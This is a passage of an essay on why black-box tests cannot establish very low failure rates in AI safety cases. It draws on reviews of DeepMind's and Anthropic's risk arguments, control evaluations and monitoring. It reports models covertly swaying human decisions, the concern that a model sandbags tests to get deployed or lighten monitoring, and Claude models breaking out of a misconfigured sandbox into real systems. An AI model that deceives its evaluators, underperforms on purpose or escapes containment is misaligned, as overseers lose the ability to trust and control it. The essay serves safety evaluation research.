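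Barrett and colleagues find only two of the five stealth tests really informative, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor. Failure on a third, a long strategic task, could reflect poor planning as easily as poor stealth. In a test of sabotaging people's decisions, models swayed the decision without detection 35–56% of the time, which is hardly evidence that they can't do it.

They conclude that the results are moderate evidence that the model lacks these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in deployment. DeepMind's argument has to explain why the tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. Its diagram includes evidence that they do, but no argument that this evidence is enough.

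The other two counter-cases concern factors outside the model. First, DeepMind assumes that human oversight will work at least as well on AI systems as on employees, without specifying who reviews what or who can stop the system. Second, testing the product doesn't show whether the company will control later changes to it or keep its safeguards in place under commercial pressure.

The historical examples in the review are less convincing. To show that harm does not require stealth, Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. But both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about deliberate scheming, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

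They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. Their grades of "moderate" and "weak" can therefore be disputed. The overlap between the nine awareness tests is easier to check because DeepMind published its tests.

### Why tests alone can't show one failure in a billion

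Barrett and colleagues also make a general argument against black-box tests, which record a system's outputs but not its internal workings. Engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion. No known method can show this by black-box testing alone, even for conventional systems.

By the zero-failure formula, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion clean tests. At one test per second that is 95 years, although a large developer could run thousands at once. The bigger obstacle is that the evaluator would need to be almost as certain of the formula's assumptions as of its result. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests miss an important part of real use, or that the graders can't recognise the failure, that doubt is a million times as large as the target failure rate, and running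 more of the same tests doesn't reduce it.

Consistent results can still support modest claims. Ten thousand tests without a failure support an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate for the kinds of input they sampled. A target failure rate also needs a unit, such as per conversation or per day, because one failure per billion conversations is about one a day for a product that handles a billion conversations daily.

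### Relying on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument about the company's own models, treating pervasive unknown misalignment separately from unknown misalignment that depends on context. Based partly on its alignment tests, Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

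That difference in strength is appropriate. If a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, 29 random tests have a 95% chance of revealing it, but reaching the same chance takes about 300,000 tests if it misbehaves in only one situation in 100,000. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

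METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They thought the risk report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

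An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited depends less on smoothness than an argument from good behaviour does. An unusual input can trigger an inclination that no test revealed, but it can't easily give the model a skill it never acquired. So an evaluator who has shown that a model can't carry out a long covert operation doesn't need to know how its inclinations vary from prompt to prompt. This is probably why METR could agree with the conclusion while doubting much of the evidence about alignment.

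The exception is a model that hides its skill. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. Poor test results would then be evidence about the model's behaviour during tests, not about its ability.

Arguments from inability also stop working as models improve. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from about the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that they would fail within a year. That was premature for this risk, since METR was still relying on such an argument in October 2026. But the margin may be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to the company's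 data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Carrying the remedies over to evaluation

Safe optimisation works best when the limit on roughness comes from outside the data, as when LoSBO uses a slope limit that an engineer knows from physics. Evaluators can at least state their assumption precisely enough for a reviewer to dispute it. For example, they could write "We assume that the model fails on long tasks at most ten times as often as in chat" instead of "the model behaves consistently".

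Justifying the assumption is much harder, because no physical law limits how quickly a language model's behaviour changes with its prompt. Evaluators can instead use evidence about the process that produced the model, as Anthropic does when it appeals to its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes. As with PACSBO's random functions, this works only if the new model is a typical product of the process.

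Evaluators can also widen their uncertainty away from the tested inputs, but without an agreed distance between prompts, they can only do this in steps, by sorting inputs into kinds and giving each its own limit. The review of DeepMind's case uses two steps, "moderate" for the tested tasks and "weak" for deployment. This keeps readers from confusing the two claims but doesn't show how much larger the risk in deployment might be. Shrinking the length scale over time transfers poorly to safety evaluation, because it corrects a bad guess only if the optimiser keeps measuring where its error bars have grown, and developers usually can't wait for such measurements before deciding whether to release a model.

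**Reserving some tests for unusual inputs** transfers well to safety assurance and raises the limit for ordinary inputs only slightly. Suppose the evaluator in the 98% example moves 500 of her 10,000 tests to ten unusual kinds of input, 50 tests for each. If every test is clean, the limit for ordinary inputs rises from 0.030% to 0.032%, while the limit for each unusual kind falls from 100% to 5.8%. If the missing 2% turns out to be one of those ten kinds, the overall limit falls from 2.03% to about 0.15%.

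If it is none of them, nothing improves. Bull avoids this guess by choosing points at random, but prompts drawn at random from all possible prompts would be nearly all gibberish, so evaluators have to choose the unusual kinds themselves. Long conversations are an obvious choice. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth.

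Testing unusual inputs can also cause harm if the sandbox fails to contain the model, as happened when Claude models broke into real systems. According to Ryan, Anthropic paused many evaluations that give models internet access in response. Unless the sandbox is secure, testers who look for a model's worst behaviour therefore face some of the problem SafeOpt addresses, which is that a test can itself cause harm.

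Safety can also rest on limits that hold even if the behavioural estimate is wrong. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day without human approval, 50 such agents can lose at most $5,000 a day, however often they fail and however irregularly they behave. This approach is the closest match to LoSBO. It works well for harms that permissions can cap, such as spending or deleting files, but is much less useful when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with bad medical advice.

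Less absolute safeguards need their own tests. Transformer describes control evaluations, in which testers assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and measure whether it can. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that expects some of its tellers to be dishonest. If a model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 uses, and two independent safeguards each miss one attempt in 300, harm gets through about once in 900 million uses. Each of these rates can be measured with far fewer than 900 million tests, but multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind gives no evidence that its layers of oversight do, and that copies of one model can all fail in the same way.

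A hard limit works only if it is actually in place. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Checking a network setting is still far easier than checking how a model will behave on every prompt.

Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal a tendency that no test input triggers. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for not trying this, since a model that doesn't exploit an opportunity may have failed to notice it or decided against it. But evaluators seldom know how often a probe misses such a tendency, so for now inspection is better for choosing where to test than for supporting a numerical limit.

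Monitoring in use gives evidence about the deployment distribution. It can also lower the 2% figure for untested inputs without anyone judging whether the model's answers are safe. If an evaluator draws 1,000 live inputs at random and all of them belong to kinds she has tested, the untested share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then about 0.33%, even if every untested input fails. The evaluator needs a clear rule for what counts as a tested kind, and she has to repeat the check as use changes.

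Monitors that look for failures directly can find them only in the material they check. The break-in that Anthropic's first search missed was discovered only because the company was assembling transcripts for METR. In the wider search that followed, Anthropic first scanned for clues such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged, about 2% of the total. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen examples withheld from the public version of the risk report, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

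Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. This is often acceptable for a chatbot whose developer can withdraw an update. Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats, which is sensible because monitoring is a much weaker defence against harm that nobody can undo.

### The case against too much caution

A critic could object that these standards would prevent any system from being released. If a function may have a spike anywhere, no finite set of measurements can certify its value at any untested point. An evaluator who allows for every conceivable trigger will reach the same verdict on a dangerous model and a harmless one, so her verdict doesn't help choose between them.

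In the simulations of cautious search, setting the norm bound too high kept most SafeOpt runs from starting. AI developers face a similar problem with safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledging that biology filters strict enough to miss very little also block a significant amount of legitimate use. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model could score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help.

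The objection shows that it is unreasonable to demand certainty about every input. But evaluators can still use random samples to put a limit on the average failure rate, even if spikes exist, and they should still state what they assume about the inputs they didn't sample. In the 98% example, reporting both 2.03% and 0.035%, along with the assumption that separates them, lets readers decide whether to accept that assumption and doesn't prevent a release.

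Critics can also point out that ordinary engineering relies on continuity. Engineers test a bridge under some loads and infer that similar loads are safe, rather than testing every possible arrangement of vehicles.

Bridge engineers have a theory of materials that explains why similar loads have similar effects and predicts where this stops being true, but software engineers have no such theory for programs in general. One small update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. For critical systems, software engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence, such as formal analysis, design reviews, controls on later changes and records from use. Barrett and colleagues ask for the same combination for AI. In lacking such a theory, a language model is closer to software than to a bridge, although its behaviour is somewhat regular across similar inputs.

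That regularity is the critic's best argument because it comes from measurements of language models. Testers used known failures to find hidden ones among similar prompts, and OpenAI forecast most real failure rates fairly well by replaying conversations. An evaluator who ignored such results and assumed that untested inputs might always fail would discard useful information.

How much weight consistent results deserve depends on how much harm a mistake could do. For a chatbot that may occasionally be rude, a developer can reasonably assume that the missing 2% fails at most ten times as often as the rest, because a wrong assumption would cause little harm before the developer noticed. The same assumption needs much stronger support for an agent that could shut down a hospital's systems. Some measured differences are far larger than tenfold. For example, one paraphrase of a harmful request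 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer about 200,000-fold. For the hospital agent, the developer should therefore test the missing kind of input or withhold the permissions that would make a failure dangerous.
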